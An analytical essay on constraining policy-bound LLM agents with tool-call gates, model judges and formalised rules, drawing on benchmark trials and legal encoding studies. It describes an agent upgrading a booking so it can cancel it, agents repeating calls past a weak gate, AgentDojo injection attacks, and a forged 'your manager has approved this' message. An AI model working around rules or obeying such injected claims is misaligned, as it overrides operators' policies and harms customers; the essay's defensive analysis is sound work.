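An agent can also depart from a procedure without making a call that could be checked. The phone company's agent often solves a problem by finding the cause, telling the customer what to change on her own phone, and confirming that it worked. The agent itself may change no records, so a gate on state-changing calls never runs. *PolicyGuide* includes a general proof that a check on certain actions can keep an agent within a procedure only if every first departure from the procedure happens at one of those actions.

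The system in *PolicyGuide* turns the policy into a flowchart in advance. Each time the customer writes, a second model tracks how far the conversation has got and gives the agent the next step. PolicyGuard also uses a second model, but only to judge proposed changes. This table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 passed in all four attempts.

| Domain | No guidance | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
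|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Phone company | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The gain is largest where the order of steps matters most. Two of PolicyGuide's developers drew up a list of required steps for the phone company and checked 160 conversations per system against it. The agent solved the task and followed every step in 56.2% of conversations with PolicyGuide, compared with 17.5% when unguided and 13.1% with PolicyGuard.

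The agent did much worse when it was given the flowchart to follow by itself. On a smaller set of retail tasks, it passed 35.0% of the tasks in all four attempts, compared with 57.5% without the flowchart and 72.5% with the second model keeping track.

Agents can ignore PolicyGuide's guidance, and its gate is weak. The gate stops the first unauthorised change after each customer message, then switches off until the next message, so an agent that immediately repeats the call isn't blocked. The second model costs about 40 cents per conversation.

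### Four ways to keep an agent within the rules

| Method | Example | When it acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block forbidden calls | NOMOS | At each proposed call | Offers no route to the goal |
| List the permitted calls in advance | SOTERIA's strict mode | Before each call | Excludes harmless calls that the plan omits |
| Guide the whole workflow | PolicyGuide | At each customer message | The agent can ignore it |
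| Have a second model judge | PolicyGuard | At each proposed change | The judge makes mistakes |

Listing permitted calls has the least evidence behind it. SOTERIA has a strict mode that allows only the calls in the plan, but He and colleagues report results only for the looser mode. In their example of strict mode's drawback, a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another. If the plan covers only the cancellation, strict mode blocks the lookup, although no rule forbids it.

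To compare a gate directly with a second model, Yu and colleagues built a judge like PolicyGuard's for the airline tasks. Task success did not differ significantly between the two. The judge needed 347 model calls over 250 conversations and made the conversations 74% longer, while the gate took about three microseconds per decision. With a small local model as the judge, 16% of tasks were passed five times in a row, compared with 32% with the gate.

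Model judges also get simple facts wrong. When Yu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to audit their checker, the model wrongly ruled that four bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline. But the same audit exposed the checker's missing refund rule. A second model seems better suited to reviewing a checker's rules, where staff can look into each disagreement, than to deciding alone whether a tool call goes through.

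### When the agent finds no permitted route

An agent that has run out of permitted options can give up or look for a way around the rules. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct of September 2026 requires the company's models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is meant to guide models from 2027, so it is a statement of intent that has not yet been tested in a trial.

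The norm doesn't specify how hard an agent should look for a permitted way to complete the task before it fails. The airline agent that transferred its customer after a formatting error broke no rule, but it would have completed the booking if it had asked one more question.

It can also be hard to tell a workaround from ordinary service. In one of He and colleagues' airline tasks, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The unguarded agent upgraded one to business class, which customers may cancel, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. Yet τ²-bench gave the agent full marks because the final records matched those of the benchmark's own solution, which suggests that the solution includes the upgrade. SOTERIA's rules would not resolve this disagreement, because they allow an agent to cancel any business-class reservation once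 it has checked that the customer has not flown, whatever the reason for the upgrade.

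## What attempts to formalise law and policy show

Whether the agent that upgraded a reservation in order to cancel it broke the airline's rules depends on what the policy means. A general game player never faces such a question, because whoever wrote the game's GDL has already settled it. Lawyers and programmers have long experience with the earlier step of turning prose written for people into rules that a machine can apply.

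The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of why this step is hard. In a 1958 essay, he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but less clearly bicycles or roller skates. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this uncertainty the open texture of general words. Drafters cannot remove it by writing more carefully, because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not decided what they want in every case. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. His example was a working army truck that local patriots want to put in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to keep it out.

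A GDL term such as `cell` has no borderline cases, but the words of a shop's policy have plenty. If the policy allows refunds for damaged goods, a phone with a cracked screen qualifies, but a phone in a dented box may not.

### A statute as a logic program

The best-known attempt to turn a statute into code is *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986). Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in the summer of 1983, without expert legal help. The complete program would have about 500 rules in the logic of Prolog. In the notation of the refund desk, the Act's first subsection looks roughly like this:

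```
acquires(X, D)  <= born_in_uk(X) & born_on(X, D) &
                   act_in_force(D) & qualifies(X, D)
qualifies(X, D) <= parent(P, X) & citizen(P, D)
qualifies(X, D) <= parent(P, X) & settled(P, D)
```

A person born in the United Kingdom while the Act is in force becomes a citizen at birth if a parent is a citizen or has settled there. The Act does not state when such a person becomes a citizen, so the team had to supply "at birth".

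Sergot and colleagues found less ambiguity than they expected, and they could usually tell which reading the drafters intended. Vague phrases such as "good character" occur only at the lowest level of detail. Most of the Act depends on concrete facts, such as where and when someone was born.

Connections between distant sections of the Act caused more work. Under section 47, a child can become legitimate when the parents marry, which can give the child a father for the purposes of the Act. The relation `parent` therefore needed a date, and every rule that used it had to change. Sergot and colleagues saw no way to avoid trial and error, since nobody can prove that a set of rules matches an English text. They tested the program on only a limited number of cases.

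They also suggested that an airline could use the same technique for its rules on refunding tickets and changing reservations, which is close to what the compilers of airline policies now do.

### How far separate encoders agree

One team's translation of a law into code cannot show whether another team would have produced the same rules. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a move among researchers from treating coding as more or less literal translation towards treating it as interpretation. If that is right, careful people coding the same law should sometimes produce different rules.

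*Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on coding law. In the first week, each separately encoded four exceptions in Australia's Copyright Act, for research, criticism, parody and news reporting. Their encodings were on average 4.27% similar. At a two-hour meeting at the start of the second week, they agreed on names and definitions for the key terms. They then separately encoded three other sections, and the average similarity rose to 57.64%.

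The first figure probably exaggerates the disagreement about the law, because people who choose different names for the same condition produce different code. The increase is also hard to interpret, since the sections changed between weeks and there were only three participants. But the encoders still interpreted the law differently after they had agreed on the terms. Witt and colleagues traced some of these differences to vagueness, ambiguous grammar and references to other parts of the law.

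A simpler law did not produce agreement either. Robohub's *We Robot conference 2 law as algorithm* reports that Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability*, the programmers worked separately with speed data from the same hour-long commute, and the number and type of tickets their programs issued varied significantly. One choice was whether to count each reading above the limit as a separate offence or a whole run of them as one. With one reading per second, a driver who speeds for a minute gets either 60 tickets or one.

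Expertise in law does not remove the variation. In preliminary results from Escher's *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, experts in law and in programming each built a tool to advise the public about the same statute, and they differed considerably in how they understood and encoded it.

Mistakes in an encoding can have severe consequences. Witt and colleagues cite Australia's "robodebt" system, in which legal errors in the code led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of false welfare debts. The resulting settlement was worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

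### How much one "yes" covers

The airline policy in τ²-bench has the same ambiguity as the speed limit. The agent must list the details and obtain an explicit "yes" before "any actions that update the booking database". Suppose the agent announces that it will cancel two reservations, the customer says "yes" once, and the agent cancels both. The second cancellation violates the policy if each change needs its own "yes", but not if one "yes" covers everything the agent has just announced.

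In the airline trial by Yu and colleagues, this choice of reading moved the violation rate without a gate from 66.3% to 36.8%. About 104 of the 353 calls therefore change from violation to permitted action, although the agent's behaviour is the same. The gate reduced violations under both readings, so the comparison between agents holds under either, but a statement such as "this agent breaks the rules two times in three" depends on which reading is used.

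#### A model as second reader

Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited the checker, the program that counted these violations, on 160 calls from the airline and retail trials. The model received the conversation up to each call, once with the full policy and once with only the clauses that the checker covers. Its judgments matched the checker's on 50.0% of the calls with the full policy and 51.6% with only those clauses.

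Two raters who answered at random would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The model's results were −0.01 and 0.02, so its agreement with the checker was no better than chance.

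Yu and colleagues then examined each of the 77 disagreements about the covered clauses:

| Reason for the disagreement | Calls |
|---|---|
| The model got a fact wrong | 30 |
| How many changes one "yes" covers | 24 |
| Whether the agent had listed the details properly | 19 |
| The checker missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

The 30 errors of fact can be resolved from the transcript. For example, the model objected to seven cabin changes because the customer might already have flown part of the trip, although every flight was still in the future. It also approved six bookings or changes with wrong baggage charges. Without the 30 errors, the two would have agreed on about 70% of the calls. Most of the remaining disagreements are the 43 over interpretation, which looking up more facts would not resolve.

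The sample deliberately included a high share of violations, so the 50% figure does not estimate agreement on ordinary calls. The result still shows why a single agreement score is a poor guide to a checker's quality. The score combines errors of fact, which require a better judge, with disagreements of interpretation, which the operator must settle.

Unlike someone who encodes a statute, an operator can change the text. It could write "one confirmation may cover all the changes you have just listed", or require a separate confirmation for each. The stricter rule protects customers from changes they did not understand, but it slows down service. Yu and colleagues also had the model review 109 calls from successful conversations that their gate would have blocked. The model classified 57 of them as permitted, and 48 of those depended on how much a "yes" covers.

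### Vague terms

Rewording a rule helps less with a vague word like "damaged", because the new wording will have borderline cases too. Sergot and colleagues had their program assume that a vague condition holds and attach it to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." A person can act on such an answer, but a gate has to allow the refund or block it, so someone must first decide whether the condition holds.

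Asking the shop's staff gives the operator control over the decision, but the customer has to wait. A rule of thumb drawn from past cases, such as counting any cracked screen as damage, is fast and consistent but will be wrong for some goods that nobody considered. A language model can read the customer's description at once, but its judgement may vary and the customer can persuade it to change its answer.

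Whichever method the operator chooses, the question should be as narrow as possible. The model in Yu and colleagues' audit made its 30 factual errors on matters that a program could check, such as dates and baggage allowances. At the refund desk, ordinary code should therefore check whether Ana has authenticated and paid by gift card, and a person or a model should decide only the question of damage.

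### Exceptions and conflicting rules

Policies often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. Ryanair's refund policy begins by saying that customers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. A later part grants refunds in special circumstances, such as when the airline refused to let the customer board. People read the second part as an exception. A literal translation into ordinary logic produces two rules of equal standing:

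```
operated & ~travelled  =>  no refund
denied_boarding        =>  refund
```

If an airline turns a passenger away from a flight that still operates, the rules both require and forbid a refund. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a checker that doesn't test for contradictions could "prove" any answer about her.

Defeasible logic avoids this by keeping both rules and giving the second priority, so the general rule applies unless a stronger rule overrides it. Witt and colleagues' participants used a version that can also mark actions as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for translating legal texts into the same kind of logic.

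GDL has no priorities, but an author can get a similar effect by adding a negated condition, such as `~denied_boarding`, to the general rule. Sergot and colleagues handled most of the Act's exceptions this way, but every new exception means editing the general rule or the list of exceptions it refers to.

Neither method determines which rule should take priority. If the policy doesn't specify this, the priority is the encoder's interpretation, and staff have to confirm it. When there are many exceptions, staff also have to consider cases in which two apply at once.

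### Facts that a gate cannot observe

A condition can be clear and still be impossible to check, so whoever encodes the rule must choose what happens when a fact is missing. Refusal, which seems the safe choice, defeats the purpose of the rule in one case in the Nationality Act.

Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. Here is a shortened version of the obvious translation, followed by a correct one:

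```
acquires(X, D) <= found_abandoned(X, D) & ~ruled_out(X)

% wrong
ruled_out(X) <= found_abandoned(X, D) & ~qualifies(X, D)

% right
ruled_out(X) <= father(F, X) & mother(M, X) &
                unqualified(F, X) & unqualified(M, X)
```

If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot derive `qualifies`, so under the wrong rule it denies citizenship to the children the provision exists to protect. The correct rule requires both parents to be known and unqualified before ruling the child out. Sergot and colleagues found that defining `unqualified` from the rest of the Act would take too many cases, so the program asks its user instead.

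Software also cannot directly observe what a user wants. For AgentDojo, which tests agents against attacks hidden in their data, Yu and colleagues wrote a policy that lets the agent add a calendar event only if the user asked for it. Their gate approximated this rule by searching the user's messages for a verb of change, such as "update" or "pay". When one user asked the agent to send an email, the gate also allowed a calendar event that an attacker had requested. When another user asked the agent to "add an event", the gate blocked it because "add" was not on its list.

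A stricter test blocks more attacks but can also prevent most of the agent's legitimate work. In AgentDojo's workplace messaging tasks, the gate allowed the agent to write only to people, channels and addresses that the user had named. The attack success rate fell from 70.5% to zero, but the agent's success rate on tasks without an attack fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Many of those tasks required the agent to act on something it found in a message, which is also what an attacker wants it to do. In the travel tasks, where users more often name the hotel or restaurant, a similar gate reduced success only from 75% to 70%.

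A gate can also make mistakes when it relies on recorded facts. If a bank's policy allows payments to anyone in the customer's transaction history, a fraudster might send the customer a small sum to get onto the list. Yu and colleagues warn of this risk but did not test it. The operator could count only payments the customer has made, but this would add a question before some legitimate refunds.

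### What the agent says

The agent can commit the shop to a refund by telling Ana that she will get her money back, before it makes any tool call. A gate on tool calls does not check that message. It also cannot easily check whether the agent listed the details of a change clearly enough before asking for a "yes", which is why Yu and colleagues left that requirement out of their checker.

Amazon sells a service that checks statements of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, as part of its Bedrock Guardrails. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

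1. A language model translates the policy into logical rules once, in advance. People can then inspect, test and correct them.
2. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion.
3. A solver compares the translations. By default, all three must agree.
4. The solver tests whether the rules and premises force the conclusion. If they do, the answer is valid. If the conclusion could be either true or false, the service returns an example of each.

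An and colleagues illustrate this with a park that charges $50 for entry, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors may pay up to half the fee with credits, which they buy in multiples of five at $0.60 per dollar of credit. If they use credits, their discount is capped at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense". The problem is to work out whether a senior with $35.40 can get in during the low season.

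| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| Money the visitor spends | $32.50 | $32.13 |
| With 10% tax on that money | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The solver found the second column, so the answer "No, $35.40 is not enough" is not valid. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both accepted that answer. The solver reliably works out what follows from a reading of the rules, but someone has to choose the reading, and here the result depends on what "final expense" means. If the tax applies to the $38.13 fee instead of the money spent, the visitor with credits pays $35.94 and "No" is correct.

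#### Measured accuracy

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 questions and answers about 59 documents, three times each, using translated rules that nobody had corrected. Their main measure, soundness, is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. Recall is the share of correct answers that the service approves.

| Method | Soundness | Recall | Wrong approvals | Correct approvals |
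|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 | 169 |
| Service, two of three agree | 99.2% | 16.9% | 14 | 191 |
| Service, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 27 | 317 |
| Three model judges, all agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 30 | 366 |
| SelfCheckGPT, a consistency check | 93.0% | 86.3% | 118 | 976 |

A service that rejected every answer would score 100% on the measure that gave Amazon's service 99.4%. Amazon's service approved 179 answers, of which ten (5.6%) were wrong, compared with 7.6% for the three model judges. The service also withheld approval from 85% of the correct answers. An and colleagues consider this acceptable because the chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the customer to a person. In a separate test on the policies of six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%.

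Human review helped on Ryanair's policy. The reviewers spent several hours correcting the rules, including the conflict over denied boarding. Before the review, the service approved 11 of the 44 correct answers and two of the 18 incorrect ones in 62 test cases. Afterwards, it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the incorrect ones. With only 18 incorrect answers, the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as 15%. The reviewers also had access to about two thirds of the cases while they worked.

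Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, far longer than a gate needs to check a tool call, so a shop could reserve it for answers that promise money. *VERAFI* (2025) uses less computation by putting the formal rules into the agent's prompt as guidance, but the agent can still misapply them.

### Cases the author did not foresee

If the abandoned child's parents turned up years later and neither of them had qualified, the program would withdraw its conclusion that the child is a citizen. Sergot and colleagues found no provision in the Act for this and concluded that its drafters had probably not thought of it. The reviewers of Ryanair's policy found a similar gap. The policy covers a death before the day of travel, but it is unclear whether it covers one on the day itself.

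Formalising a policy can expose such gaps in time to fill them. Others will appear only when a customer's question exposes them. A gate then applies whatever its rules imply, whether or not the author intended it. A model may fill the gap sensibly but without saying so, as the models did in the game `farmers`.

The better reply is usually to let a person decide and to give that decision a place in the rules. The Act does this when it lets a minister replace a limit of twelve months with one of six years in special circumstances. Sergot and colleagues wrote one rule for the normal case and another with the minister's decision as an extra condition. The refund desk could treat unusual refunds the same way:

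```
role(staff)

legal(staff, allow(O, M))      <= true(paid(O, C, P)) & method(M)
legal(agent, refund(O, M))     <= true(paid(O, C, P)) &
                                  true(authenticated(C)) &
                                  true(confirmed(O, M)) &
                                  true(allowed(O, M))

next(allowed(O, M)) <= does(staff, allow(O, M))
next(allowed(O, M)) <= true(allowed(O, M))
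```

The old rule for `refund` stays in place, but if Ana's gift card has expired, a member of staff can now allow a refund to her credit card. Ana still has to authenticate and agree. This takes staff time, and two employees may decide similar cases differently unless someone records the decisions and eventually turns them into policy. The software must also accept `allow` only from a staff account. If the agent could set it, a customer could get an exception by sending a message that begins "your manager has approved this".
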